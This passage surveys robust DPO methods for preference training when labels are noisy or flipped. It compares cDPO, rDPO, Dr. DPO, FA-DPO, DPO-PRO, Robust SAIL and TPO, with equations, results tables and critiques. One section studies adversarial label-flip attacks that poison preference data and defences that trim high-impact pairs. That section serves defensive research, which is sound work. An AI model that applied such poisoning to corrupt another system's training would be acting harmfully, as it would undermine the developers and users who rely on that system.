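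The true flip rate in HH is unknown, so they tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4. They chose 0.1 by accuracy on part of the test set, then used the same value for cDPO. With Llama-2-7B, rDPO improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred responses by 51.2% over the fine-tuned starting model, compared with 45.8% for DPO and 39.2% for cDPO. With GPT-2-large, the methods ranked the same, with improvements of 24.3%, 22.2% and 18.3%. The comparison somewhat favours rDPO, because it was the only method for which they tuned ε.

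### cDPO, rDPO and Dr. DPO on the same flips

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), who invented none of the three methods, compared them in *CompassDPO*. They trained Pythia-2.8B for one epoch on PKU-SafeRLHF-30K, a dataset of about 27,000 training pairs labelled for safety, after randomly flipping 0% to 30% of the labels. For the win rate, GPT-4.1 mini judged whether each model's response was safer than the dataset's preferred one. MD-Judge, a safety classifier, measured the share of unsafe responses.

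| Method | Win rate, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | Unsafe, 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 44.23 | 45.07 | 43.16 | 41.82 | 57.14 | 60.78 | 66.29 | 69.05 |
| cDPO | 45.27 | 44.43 | 43.86 | 42.72 | 60.28 | 66.17 | 67.04 | 71.30 |
| rDPO | 46.54 | 46.30 | 44.10 | 42.96 | 57.77 | 59.02 | 60.90 | 65.65 |
| Dr. DPO | 57.41 | 56.57 | 54.81 | 52.93 | 17.04 | 19.92 | 24.56 | 31.95 |
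| CompassDPO | 59.92 | 58.18 | 56.51 | 55.14 | 13.03 | 17.04 | 18.92 | 22.06 |

Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to implausible pairs, performs far better than both corrections. But its lead over DPO is already 13 points with no added flips and shrinks to 11 points with 30% added. Liu and colleagues conclude that cDPO and rDPO slow the decline. rDPO does slow the rise in unsafe responses, which is 7.9 points against 11.9 for DPO, but its win rate falls by more than DPO's. DPO had only a small improvement to lose, since the model before any preference training had a win rate of 40.18% and gave unsafe responses 73.31% of the time.

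cDPO and rDPO may also have been at a disadvantage. The implementation details give β′ = 1 for Dr. DPO but no ε for cDPO or rDPO, and refer to the settings recommended in the original papers. If ε stayed fixed while the true flip rate rose from 0% to 30%, both methods were mostly tested with the wrong ε.

On three larger models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters and trained without added flips, MD-Judge classified 25% to 38% of cDPO's responses as unsafe, compared with 11% to 27% for DPO and 4% to 7% for rDPO. Losses that push the margins up harder gave fewer unsafe responses, so rDPO's advantage may come partly from stronger training towards the preferred, safer responses. Stronger safety training also has a drawback, as CompassDPO refused harmless requests more often than DPO on Llama-3.2-3B, and Dr. DPO refused them more often still.

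Liu and colleagues' own method can be read as cDPO with a separate smoothing weight for each pair:

$$(1-w_i)\,\ell(m_i)+w_i\,\ell(-m_i)=\ell(m_i)+w_i m_i$$

After the first 30% of training, the method assigns positive smoothing weights to a few pairs with the most negative margins and zero to the rest, with the average weight in each batch capped at 0.3. In a batch of the three example pairs, pair 3 gets a smoothing weight of 0.9. This lowers its gradient weight from 0.818 to −0.082, so training moves slightly against the observed label. A second step pulls unusually high losses towards the 70th percentile of the batch. On Pythia-2.8B, this step alone helped more than smoothing alone.

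CompassDPO replaces the uniform correction with a separate assessment of each pair, based on the model's own margins. Like Dr. DPO, it has difficulty with correct labels that are unlikely under the model. In the paper's experiments, performance fell when the smoothing budget became too large, which the authors attribute to its effect on difficult pairs and near-ties. Removing high-loss pairs altogether, instead of capping them, lowered general capability and increased unnecessary refusals.

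### Flip rates that depend on the example

Annotators probably make more mistakes on long or difficult responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives each pair its own flip probability ε in the noisy-label likelihood. Its method, FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO), predicts ε with a logistic regression on the two responses' lengths, probabilities under the model and implicit scores, using the average and absolute difference of each.

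The gradient weight is DPO's weight multiplied by

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)}{(1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(m)+\varepsilon}$$

At ε = 0 this is ordinary DPO. At ε = 0.5 the pair has no effect, and above 0.5 the sign changes, so the model learns the reverse of the observed label. Training first warms up the regression, then alternates between updating it and updating the language model.

Two theorems support the method. The first is that minimising the loss on corrupted data recovers the same preferences as clean data would, provided the flip probabilities are right, and the second is that gradient descent finds those probabilities quickly, provided the model's preferences are right. Neither theorem covers learning both at once, which is harder. When 60% of the labels for a pair favour A, the true share could be 60% with no flips, 75% with a flip rate of 30%, or 100% with a flip rate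 of 40%. Only the assumption that flips depend on the chosen features can separate these cases.

FA-DPO's features are also the same whichever response the annotator preferred, so it can learn that pairs with very unequal lengths have unreliable labels, but not that annotators' mistakes tend to favour the longer response. Representing that bias would require a higher flip probability when the shorter response is better.

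In the experiments, Xu, Ye and colleagues used a random logistic model of the features and flipped every pair whose predicted flip probability exceeded 0.8. They adjusted the model to flip the desired share of labels. The table shows the accuracy of Pythia-1B on clean test pairs from UltraFeedback and from HH_Golden, whose preferred and rejected responses are much easier to tell apart.

| Labels flipped | UltraFeedback, DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO | HH_Golden, DPO | cDPO | rDPO | FA-DPO |
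| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 68.22 | 67.20 | 70.13 | 73.05 | 98.89 | 99.24 | 96.80 | 99.61 |
| 10% | 61.77 | 62.57 | 65.90 | 67.20 | 93.50 | 93.20 | 96.67 | 99.17 |
| 20% | 58.63 | 59.00 | 61.70 | 69.77 | 83.53 | 82.50 | 87.83 | 98.10 |
| 30% | 55.43 | 56.67 | 56.87 | 70.97 | 73.30 | 73.30 | 73.73 | 99.02 |
| 40% | 51.87 | 53.93 | 47.67 | 70.77 | 58.63 | 60.87 | 56.80 | 98.83 |

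rDPO beats DPO at flip rates of 10% to 30% and does worse at 40%, where its accuracy on UltraFeedback is below chance. Its correction needs correct labels on similar pairs to cancel the flipped ones. Here similar pairs were flipped together, so the extra push strengthened the errors.

FA-DPO's performance hardly drops, but the test suits it unusually well. The flips are a deterministic function of the features, from the same logistic family that FA-DPO fits, and real mistakes are unlikely to be this predictable. Xu, Ye and colleagues gave FA-DPO only the length features in these runs to create some mismatch. Even so, its predicted flip probabilities clearly separated flipped pairs from unflipped ones, and once a method can identify the flipped pairs, it only has to reverse them.

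The run on UltraFeedback without added flips is more informative about ordinary annotation errors. FA-DPO's accuracy there was 2.3 points above the best competitor's, but its win rate of 66.85% was about the same as DPO's 67.00%. Accuracy also depends heavily on the warm-up. On HH_Golden with 20% of labels flipped, it was between 96.8% and 98.6% with a warm-up. Without one, it was between 77.0% and 85.0%, roughly the same as ordinary DPO.

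FA-DPO's advantage carried over to larger models under the same kind of flips. On UltraFeedback with 40% of the labels flipped, Llama-3.1-8B reached 78.87% with FA-DPO and 64.96% with DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 78.49% with FA-DPO and 62.05% with DPO.

### Flips chosen by an adversary

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, consider an attacker who chooses which K of the N labels to flip, and a defender who knows only an upper limit on K. They work with log-linear models. If v is the difference between the features of the preferred and rejected responses, the DPO gradient of a pair is −βσ(−m)v, and flipping the label changes it to βσ(m)v. The flip therefore adds βv to the gradient, whatever the current parameters are.

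This identity shows why rDPO depends on the flips being random. On average, random flips add εβ times the mean of v to the gradient, and rDPO's correction subtracts this term. An attacker's flips add β/N times the sum of v over the pairs the attacker selects, which may point in a quite different direction from the mean.

The length of βv is the pair's impact score. It is the same before and after a flip, so the defender can compute it from the corrupted data before training. Trim-K Robust-DPO removes the K pairs with the highest scores, which are the pairs whose flips would do the most damage, without trying to identify which pairs were flipped. Soft-Trim-K keeps all pairs but gives the top K weights that shrink exponentially with rank. The score does not depend on the margin, unlike a loss-based adversary's choice of pairs.

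Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the sorted scores. The authors prove that, for any K flips, the gradient under Trim-K differs from the clean DPO gradient by at most

$$\frac{K s_{K+1}+\sum_{j\le K}s_j}{N}+\frac{K s_{K+1}}{N-K}$$

The first term covers the loss of clean data, and the second covers the flips that remain after trimming. This bound cannot show that trimming helps, because the same reasoning gives ordinary DPO a bound of Σⱼ≤ₖ sⱼ/N, which is never larger. If all scores equal s and K is 30% of the data, the bounds are 1.03s for Trim-K and 0.30s for DPO. Yang and colleagues also give a tighter version that uses the actual effect of the removed data, but they acknowledge that its guarantee does not rank methods. Trimming is worthwhile when the removed pairs would have contributed about the same average gradient as the rest.

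To derive a bound on the trained parameters from the gradient bound, they assume that training stays within a bounded region. Without this assumption, even a small constant gradient error can move the parameters further from the clean solution at every step.

The main experiments train a linear scoring layer on fixed 384-dimensional sentence embeddings rather than a language model. They use 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, and the attacker flips 30% of the labels. The performance metric is the KL divergence from the model that DPO learns on clean data, measured over sets of 100 candidate responses, and lower is better.

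When the attacker flipped the pairs with the highest scores, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for Soft-Trim-K and 0.018 for Trim-K. This is the ideal case for trimming because Trim-K removed exactly the flipped pairs, and the remaining 0.018 comes from training on 70% of the data. In the second attack, the attacker chose flips to move the model towards a particular target. With a quadratic penalty for leaving the reference parameters added to all three methods, DPO reached 0.1296, Soft-Trim-K 0.1232 and Trim-K 0.1176, so most of the damage from the targeted attack remained.

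On three datasets, the penalised versions of both methods had a lower divergence than DPO when the attacker flipped 20% to 30% of the labels. With fewer flips, the defence could do more harm than it prevented. The pairs with the highest scores are those whose responses differ most, and they are often the most informative if their labels are right.

### What the noise models assume

All these corrections need some knowledge of the flip rate. Suppose A is truly preferred 80% of the time and a tenth of the labels are flipped, so 74% of the observed labels favour A. rDPO recovers 80% if the assumed flip rate, ε, is 0.1, but gives 90% if ε is 0.2. At 0.3 the loss has no minimum. With cDPO, an ε that is too high only moves the answer closer to 50%, which is a safer error. Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing ε by cross-validation. With random flips this can work even if the validation labels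 are noisy, because the flips shrink the differences in accuracy between models without changing the models' order. If the flips depend on the content, a model that has learned the errors may score best. When no single value of ε is defensible, the alternative is to train for the worst case over a range of label probabilities, as DPO-PRO does.

The assumption of a true label is harder to check. If 60% of users prefer A and nobody makes a mistake, rDPO gives A a 62.5% chance of winning at ε = 0.1 and 100% at ε = 0.4, because it treats some or all of the minority's labels as errors. cDPO gives 58% and 52% at the same values. ε is also hard to interpret in the HH results, where rDPO did best with ε = 0.1 even though at least 25% of the feedback was reportedly inconsistent. Some of that inconsistency may be honest disagreement, but we can't tell how much from the labels alone.

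The assumption that errors are independent matters most for the random model. rDPO stays correct on average even if flips are correlated, but any one dataset may then fall further from that average. Suppose 100 annotators label 100 pairs each, and each annotator has a 10% chance of misreading the instructions and reversing every label. The expected flip rate is still 10%, but its standard deviation is 3 percentage points, compared with 0.3 if every label flipped independently. Errors can also be correlated among pairs taken from one ranking, since a single misplaced response can make several pairs wrong. The IMDb test built six pairs from each set of four reviews but flipped their labels independently, so it did not include this kind of error.

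## DPO-PRO and the worst-case label for a fixed pair

rDPO needs a flip rate, and its answer can go badly wrong if that rate is too high. Another option is to let an adversary choose each pair's label probability within set limits. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, do this in a method they call DPO-PRO. The prompt and the two responses stay fixed, and the adversary changes only how likely each response is to win.

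### The case for robustness to labels alone

Kim and colleagues argue that developers control how they collect prompts and responses, so uncertainty about these shrinks as data accumulate. Iterative versions of DPO reduce it further by continually refreshing the prompts and responses. Uncertainty about preferences persists because annotators disagree, contradict themselves and change their minds, and AI judges and reward models make mistakes. Kim and colleagues also argue that an adversary that controls whole examples can put weight on very unlikely prompts and responses, which makes training too cautious.

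The argument about prompts works if the developer can sample the prompts that the deployed model will receive, for instance from its logs. It is much weaker for a fixed public dataset, since a million more coding prompts would not show what patients ask. The complaint about unlikely prompts also needs qualifying, because KLDPO and TV-DR-DPO only reweight pairs already in the data, so their excess caution comes from concentrating on a few high-loss pairs.

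Jian and Yang directly compared robustness to prompts with robustness to labels. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on emotion data with only one or the other, then changed the reward function that determines the correct preferences. This change should favour label robustness, but its average accuracy was 83.28%, compared with 85.02% for prompt robustness and 82.93% for DPO. When they replaced words in the prompts with synonyms, the two methods had similar accuracy, at 84.30% and 84.69%. The experiment used one small model and an artificial shift, but the results don't support the idea that label robustness is enough. One likely reason for the weak result is that accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, while label robustness mainly limits its size.

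### The largest loss when a label may be flipped

In the simplest case, each pair has one observed label, and the adversary may move up to a share ρ of its probability to the reversed label. If it moves a share s, the expected loss is

$$(1-s)\,\ell(m)+s\,\ell(-m)=\ell(m)+s\,m,\qquad 0\le s\le\rho$$

because reversing a label raises the loss by m. For a positive margin, the adversary does the most harm with s = ρ. For a negative margin a flip would lower the loss, so the adversary leaves the label alone. The worst-case loss is therefore

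$$\ell_{\text{rob}}(m)=\ell(m)+\rho\,\max(m,0)$$

Jian and Yang use the same loss as one component of TPO. Its slope at a positive margin is ρ − σ(−m), which is zero when

$$m^*=\log\frac{1-\rho}{\rho},\qquad 0<\rho<\tfrac12$$

At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is about 2.2, and the model assigns the observed label a probability of 90%. DPO would keep raising the margin without limit. If ρ is at least one half, the best margin is zero and the model learns nothing from the pair.

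For positive margins, this is exactly the label smoothing of cDPO, with ρ in place of the flip rate ε. The two differ when the margin is negative, because cDPO then lowers the loss relative to DPO and the worst-case version does not. In the three-pair example with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, pairs 1 and 2 have the same losses under both methods at ρ = 0.1, but pair 3 has a loss of 1.701 under the worst-case version and 1.551 under cDPO. Pair 3 gets 73% of the gradient weight under the worst-case version, compared with 71% under cDPO and 62% under DPO.

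So the method protects against overconfidence in labels the model has already learned, but it does not discount labels that contradict the model's current ranking. If pair 3's label is wrong, training still pushes the model strongly towards the wrong answer, and the penalty takes effect only once the margin is positive.

Limiting each pair separately also weakens the adversary. When it can flip at most a tenth of each label, the mean loss in the example rises from 0.767 to 0.851. If it could divide the same total amount of flipping freely among the pairs, it would use all of it on pair 1, which has the largest margin, and raise the mean to 0.967.

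### Soft labels and a limit that depends on them

DPO-PRO starts from a soft label q, an estimate of the probability that response A beats response B. The margin m is A's implicit score minus B's. The adversary may replace q with any probability p that satisfies

$$\frac{(p-q)^2}{q(1-q)}\le\rho$$

The left-hand side is the χ² divergence between the two label distributions. The expected loss is linear in p, so the worst case is always at one end of the permitted interval:

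$$\hat p=\begin{cases}\max\{0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m>0\\[2pt] \min\{1,\;q+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\} & \text{if } m\le 0\end{cases}$$

As long as the interval stays between 0 and 1, the robust loss is

$$q\,\ell(m)+(1-q)\,\ell(-m)+\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\;|m|$$

The first two terms are the DPO loss for a soft label. The third penalises a large margin in either direction, most strongly when opinion is evenly divided. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when A's chance of winning equals the end of the interval nearer to 50%, or exactly 50% if the interval contains that value. The table gives this chance for the three radii that Kim and colleagues tested:

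| Soft label for A | DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | ρ = 0.03 | ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 52% | 50% |
| 80% | 80% | 76% | 73% | 67% |
| 90% | 90% | 87% | 85% | 81% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

At ρ = 0.1, the best margin is zero for every pair with less than about 65% agreement. This is a reasonable response to a divided public. Dr. DPO at its default setting instead pushes a 60–40 split towards unanimity.

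The last row is more troubling. The adversary cannot change a label of 0% or 100%, so DPO-PRO with ordinary binary labels is ordinary DPO. The method therefore protects a pair on which nine out of ten annotators agreed, but not one judged by a single careless annotator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that binary labels add no regularisation and suggest replacing 1 with 1 − ε before applying the method. This works, but it brings back an assumed error rate that is the same for every pair.

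If q is the average of n independent votes, its standard error is √(q(1−q)/n), so a radius of ρ = 1/n lets the adversary move q by one standard error. A radius of 0.1 corresponds to ten votes, and 0.008 to 125. The width of the interval therefore varies with q as sampling error does. More votes would reduce sampling error, but the method is motivated by errors that more data cannot remove. The interval is also too narrow for unanimous votes, since ten annotators will all choose A about 5% of the time even if only 74% of people prefer it.

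Soft labels can come from several annotators' votes, repeated queries to an AI judge, the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible answers, or a reward model combined with the Bradley–Terry formula. Repeated queries measure whether a judge is consistent, but not whether it is right. A judge that always favours longer responses will produce soft labels near 0% or 100%, and DPO-PRO will treat these biased labels as reliable.

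DPO-PRO adds very little computation. Each pair needs a comparison and a square root, and both losses come from a margin that DPO already calculates. WDPO, by contrast, needs a second gradient. KLDPO also adds little computation, so DPO-PRO's advantage over it is mostly that the formula is exact. By Danskin's theorem, the training code can treat p̂ as a constant when it computes the gradient. The paper's proof requires a unique worst case, which doesn't exist at m = 0, where every pair starts. This does little harm, because the formula still gives a valid subgradient there. Obtaining the soft labels can take far more work than training with them. For the public-health experiment below, the researchers queried a judge ten times for each of 9,500 pairs.

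### Experiments with softened and reversed labels

The main experiment uses UltraFeedback, a dataset of 60,000 preference pairs, and the 3.8-billion-parameter model Phi-3-mini. A reward model, Eurus-7B, supplied the true preference probability q*. To simulate noise, Kim and colleagues trained on

$$q_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\,q^*+\alpha\,(1-q^*)$$

A pair with a true probability of 95% gets a soft label of 68% at α = 0.3 and 41% at α = 0.6. The lower noise level therefore weakens every preference without reversing any, and the higher one reverses them all. The table gives the percentage of responses that beat the dataset's preferred response, according to a reward model and to GPT-4o-mini:

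| Method | Reward model, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 | GPT-4o-mini, α = 0 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 29.80 | 28.23 | 21.77 | 43.77 | 36.19 | 26.97 |
| Dr. DPO | 29.40 | 29.14 | 21.36 | 44.85 | 38.84 | 25.51 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.008 | 32.56 | 27.76 | 22.02 | 43.24 | 35.17 | 28.75 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.03 | 31.31 | 27.70 | 23.21 | 41.71 | 33.33 | 28.98 |
| DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 | 27.20 | 27.04 | 24.06 | 40.33 | 33.54 | 27.97 |

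The paper claims that DPO-PRO beats both baselines at every noise level on the reward-model measures, but in its own results at α = 0.3, DPO and Dr. DPO both beat all three versions of DPO-PRO. Their average rewards are also higher, at 729 for DPO and 754 for Dr. DPO, compared with at most 713 for DPO-PRO. DPO-PRO's clearest gain according to the reward model, 2.8 points without noise, disappears when GPT-4o-mini is the judge.

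DPO-PRO does win at α = 0.6, but this setting favours methods that learn little. All the soft labels then lie between 40% and 60%. At ρ = 0.1, the adversary's interval around every label contains 50%, so the best margin is zero on every pair and ideal preference training would leave the model unchanged. That is better than learning reversed preferences, but a developer who suspected such labels would do better to discard them.

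The Dr. DPO results are also hard to interpret. The appendix gives the Dr. DPO loss as β′ log E[exp(ℓ/β′)], which gives more weight to high-loss pairs. This is KLDPO's penalised loss, whereas the published Dr. DPO loss has the opposite sign on β′. If the code follows the appendix, the experiment did not test Dr. DPO.

A second experiment uses data from ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit that sends health messages to mothers by phone. Health workers can call only some of the mothers each week, so the programme needs a rule for choosing them. Llama 3 8B had to turn an instruction, such as giving priority to young and low-income mothers, into a reward function. A simulation with 2,100 mothers and 210 calls a week then showed whom that function would favour, and GPT-4o-mini compared the outcomes.

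| Noise | DPO | Dr. DPO | DPO-PRO, ρ = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α = 0 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
| α = 0.3 | 45.0 | 54.8 | 63.9 |

With noise, DPO-PRO leads Dr. DPO by 9 points and DPO by 19, but without noise it trails DPO by 20. Its win rate rises by almost 29 points when noise is added to the labels, which the paper doesn't explain. The whole dataset has only 190 instructions, and there are no error bars, so chance may account for much of these differences. The judge model also produced the training labels.

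The paper gives two examples of the learned functions, both for a request to favour young and elderly mothers. The DPO function also included bonuses for low education and low income, which the request did not mention. The DPO-PRO function left out income but still included the bonus for low education.

### When the current model writes the responses

DPO-PRO trains on a fixed set of responses, but in online alignment the current model writes new pairs during training, and annotators or a reward model label them. A systematic labelling error can then reinforce itself, because the model learns to write what the labeller wrongly favours, which changes the later pairs.

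Li, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Oracle-Robust Online Alignment for Large Language Models*, add a worst-case label to this setting. They call the source of the labels the preference oracle and let an adversary change each of its probabilities by at most ρ. They start from SAIL, an online counterpart of DPO whose loss averages over two responses from the current model. The worst-case loss is

$$L_\rho(\theta)=L_{\text{SAIL}}(\theta)+\rho\,\mathbb E_{x,\;y_1,y_2\sim\pi_\theta}\big[|m(x,y_1,y_2)|\big]$$

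where m is the difference between the two implicit scores. The derivation is the same as for a single flipped label, except that the oracle's probability lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the adversary can move it in either direction. This replaces max(m, 0) with |m|. The authors call the extra term a sensitivity penalty, since it measures how much the loss can change when the oracle's probabilities do.

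The formula is exact only if no interval extends below 0 or above 1. At ρ = 0.1, under the Bradley–Terry model, this excludes any pair whose rewards differ by more than 2.2. A language model can easily produce such a pair, with one good answer and one useless one, but the formula then only overstates the worst case. Using the same ρ for every pair is a more serious limitation, because a reward model's errors probably grow as the text becomes less like its training data, and online training may lead the language model towards such text.

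The penalty also differs from DPO-PRO's in that it depends on which responses the model generates. Li and colleagues give an example with two possible responses that are equally likely under the reference model. If training shifts the log-odds between them by θ, the average absolute shift over sampled pairs is 2|θ|σ(θ)σ(−θ). This rises to about 0.45 near θ = 1.5, then falls to 0.001 at θ = 10, because the two samples are then almost always the same response. A model that has collapsed onto one answer therefore receives almost no penalty, even though it is far from the reference. Li and colleagues use the example only to show that the penalty is not convex.

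Their convergence guarantee has to cope with this lack of convexity and with the kink in |m|. It concerns the Moreau envelope, a smoothed version of the objective F:

$$F_\lambda(\theta)=\min_u\Big\{F(u)+\frac{1}{2\lambda}\|u-\theta\|^2\Big\}$$

After Õ(1/ε²) sampled comparisons, the expected squared gradient of the envelope is at most ε, so the returned parameters are close to a point where the robust objective is almost flat. Either point could still be a poor solution, since a nearly flat point can be a poor local minimum or a saddle point. The objective also may not be nearly flat at the returned parameters themselves. For F = |θ| and λ = 1, the envelope's gradient at θ = 0.01 is 0.01, but the slope of F there is 1. Finding the nearby flat point requires another optimisation.

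The theorem also assumes a log-linear model with bounded parameters, a finite set of responses and a smooth SAIL loss, and it holds separately for each value of ρ. If the chosen radius is too small to include the true preferences, the algorithm still converges, but to a solution for the wrong set of oracles.

The experiments follow the theory closely and do not fine-tune a language model. Qwen2.5-0.5B supplied 12 candidate responses per prompt and their reference probabilities, and the trained policy had only seven parameters. The observed oracle favoured a stylistic feature whenever it conflicted with the true reward, by up to 7.5 percentage points in the central setting. With a training radius of 0.075, the averages over ten seeds were:

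| | Loss under the true oracle | Loss under the worst oracle | Average absolute log-odds shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAIL | 0.6923 | 0.6960 | 0.4928 |
| Robust SAIL | 0.6931 | 0.6932 | 0.0025 |

Robust SAIL had the lower worst-case loss on all ten seeds. But a loss of 0.6931 is log 2, the value at the start of training, and a shift of 0.0025 means the policy has probably hardly moved. The untrained reference policy has a loss of log 2 under every oracle, so it would have done at least as well in the worst case. The comparison confirms that the penalty reduces sensitivity, but at this radius it does so by preventing almost all learning.

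Li and colleagues had to reduce the radius to a fortieth of the actual error to keep the true reward within 0.001 of ordinary SAIL's. They recognise the trade-off and conclude that the choice depends on how much risk a developer will accept. When the error is unknown, they suggest using validation results or disagreement among annotators to set ρ.

### Uncertainty about the reward

Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, an extended abstract from the AAMAS conference, put the uncertainty on the reward instead of the label. They assume that each response's true reward lies within κ(x, y) of its estimate, and maximise the lowest possible reward. The adversary then subtracts κ from every estimate, and the optimal policy becomes

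$$\pi_{\text{rob}}(y\mid x)\propto\pi(y\mid x)\,e^{-\kappa(x,y)/\beta}$$

where π is the policy that ordinary DPO would produce. In principle this needs no retraining. With β at 0.1, an extra uncertainty of 0.2 reduces a response's relative probability by a factor of about 7. Uncertainty that is equal for all responses to a prompt cancels.

κ is calculated from the number of times each response was compared with others, which gives lower probabilities to responses with few comparisons. This suits problems with a few repeated options. In a small grid world with uneven data, the robust policy earned an average return of 0.609, compared with 0.570 for DPO. Most of a language model's responses are new, and the theorem behind κ doesn't cover responses that have never been compared.

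For their language-model test, Ahmed and colleagues therefore replaced κ with a score based on the model's own margins. On HH with Qwen2.5-0.5B, accuracy stayed at 58% (95% confidence interval 48% to about 67%). The average log-probability gap between preferred and rejected responses grew from 21.97 to 23.05, although a more pessimistic policy should have a smaller gap.

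## TPO, which combines group, prompt and label robustness

TPO lets an adversary simultaneously change the labels, the prompts and the share of the data that comes from each group. The label component is the familiar worst-case loss for a flipped label, ℓ(m) + ρ·max(m, 0), and the group component is a restricted version of group robust preference optimisation. The prompt component perturbs the prompts' embeddings. Jian and Yang also trained models with each component on its own, so their results indicate which one helps most.

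### Separate limits for each change

Let α_g be group g's share of the training data. TPO's ambiguity set contains every distribution of the form

$$Q=\sum_{g}\omega_g\;Q_g^X(x)\;P_g^V(y_1,y_2\mid x)\;Q_g^S(\text{label}\mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

that respects three limits. The group weights ω must be within total-variation distance ρ^ω of α. Each group's prompt distribution must be within Wasserstein distance ρ^X of the observed one. For each pair, the adversary may move at most a share ρ^S of the label's probability to the reversed label. The adversary cannot change the middle factor, P_g^V.

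A set like this is rectangular, meaning that any permitted choice of labels can go with any permitted choice of prompts. The name fits the geometry. In a rectangle, each coordinate has its own range, while in a disc a large value of one coordinate leaves less room for the other. Rectangularity allows TPO to solve the adversary's problem from the inside out:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\omega}\ \sum_g\omega_g\ \max_{Q_g^X}\ \mathbb E_{x,\,y_1,\,y_2}\Big[\max_{Q_g^S}\ \mathbb E_{Q_g^S}[\ell]\Big]$$

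It finds the worst labels for each pair first, then the worst prompts given those labels, and finally the worst group weights.

For the three pairs with margins of 2, 0.5 and −1.5, suppose that pairs 1 and 2 belong to group A and pair 3 to group B. With the prompts unchanged and the other two radii at 0.1, the losses are:

| What the adversary changes | Loss of group A | Loss of group B | Weight of group B | Total loss |
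| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.301 | 1.701 | 0.333 | 0.767 |
| Labels | 0.426 | 1.701 | 0.333 | 0.851 |
| Group weights | 0.301 | 1.701 | 0.433 | 0.908 |
| Both | 0.426 | 1.701 | 0.433 | 0.978 |

Together, the two changes add 0.211. This is slightly less than the sum of their separate effects, 0.223, because the group adversary moves weight away from the pairs whose labels are worth flipping.

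TPO limits each kind of change separately. A single total-variation limit would need a radius of up to 0.19 to cover every combination of these two changes, and an adversary could then put all of the extra weight on one pair. But TPO's rectangular set allows every change at full strength at once, which may be too pessimistic. TPO also does not cover dataset-level changes that cannot be broken down into permitted changes to groups, prompts and labels.

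### One training step

Each step of TPO starts with a batch of pairs from every group and then has three stages:

1. For each pair, compute the gradient of the label-robust loss with respect to the prompt's token embeddings, and move the embeddings a short way in that direction. If the total shift δ is too long, shorten it to the permitted length.
2. Compute each group's mean loss on the shifted prompts. Raise the weights of high-loss groups as in group robust preference optimisation, with step size η_ω, then bring the weights back within ρ^ω of the training shares.
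3. Update the model on the weighted loss, holding the shifts and the group weights fixed.

In the three-pair example with η_ω at 0.1, group B's weight would rise from 0.333 to 0.362 after one step and reach its limit of 0.433 on the fourth, if the losses stayed the same.

The label part of this procedure is exact. The group part has an exact objective, but the weights approach the worst case gradually. Most of the approximations are in the prompt part. By Wasserstein duality, the exact worst case over prompts is

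$$\min_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho^X+\frac1n\sum_i\max_{\delta}\Big[\ell_{\text{rob}}(h_i+\delta)-\frac\gamma2\|\delta\|^2\Big]\Big\}$$

where h is the prompt embedding. Finding the best γ at every step would be too expensive, so Jian and Yang fix it at 0.1 or 1. The result is still an upper bound on the worst case. They then also require ‖δ‖² ≤ 2ρ^X for every prompt. The Wasserstein limit applies only to the average, so the exact adversary could move a few prompts much further, and the capped loss no longer bounds what that adversary can do.

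The settings simplify the method further. Jian and Yang take a single ascent step of size 0.001 from δ = 0, where the penalty has no slope, so γ does not affect the shift. The cap matters only if the gradient's norm exceeds √(2ρ^X)/0.001, which is 14 at the smallest radius they considered and 141 at the largest. If most gradients are smaller, ρ^X usually has no effect on training either, and to first order the prompt component adds 0.0005‖∇ℓ‖² to the loss. WDPO adds a similar penalty, but for the whole input rather than the prompt alone. Jian and Yang have not released their code, which would help show whether the cap ever applies.

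The shifted prompt keeps its old responses and label. This is reasonable for a small change in wording, but a different prompt would usually lead to different responses, and perhaps a different preference between them. The same shift applies to both the trained model and the reference model, so every margin still starts at zero and the prompt component has no effect until the two models diverge.

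Jian and Yang prove that the error in the trained parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4), where n is the size of the smallest group. WDPO's parameter error shrinks at the same rate, but with n as the size of the whole dataset. If the smallest group has 3% of the data, as in the tests below, the bound is about 2.4 times as large as it would be if n were the size of the whole dataset. The theorem assumes a log-linear model and an exact maximum over unbounded shifts, so it does not cover the single capped step used in training.

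### How the tests create a shift

Jian and Yang built a preference dataset from a public collection of emotional texts. For each prompt they sampled eight completions and scored them with the same mix of anger and fear as in the KLDPO emotion test, where α is the weight on anger. The highest- and lowest-scoring completions became a preference pair, unless their scores differed by less than 0.02. Training used α = 0.2, which mostly rewards fear. K-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts points into clusters around their averages, divided the text embeddings into six groups. The tests then changed the data in four ways:

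- **Groups:** the six groups made up 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3% of the training data, but had equal shares in the test.
- **Prompts:** a synonym replaced at most one word per prompt, chosen from a list of six words such as "happy" and "afraid".
- **Preferences:** α rose from 0.2 to 0.8, so that the reward mostly favoured anger.
- **Combined:** all three changes applied at once.

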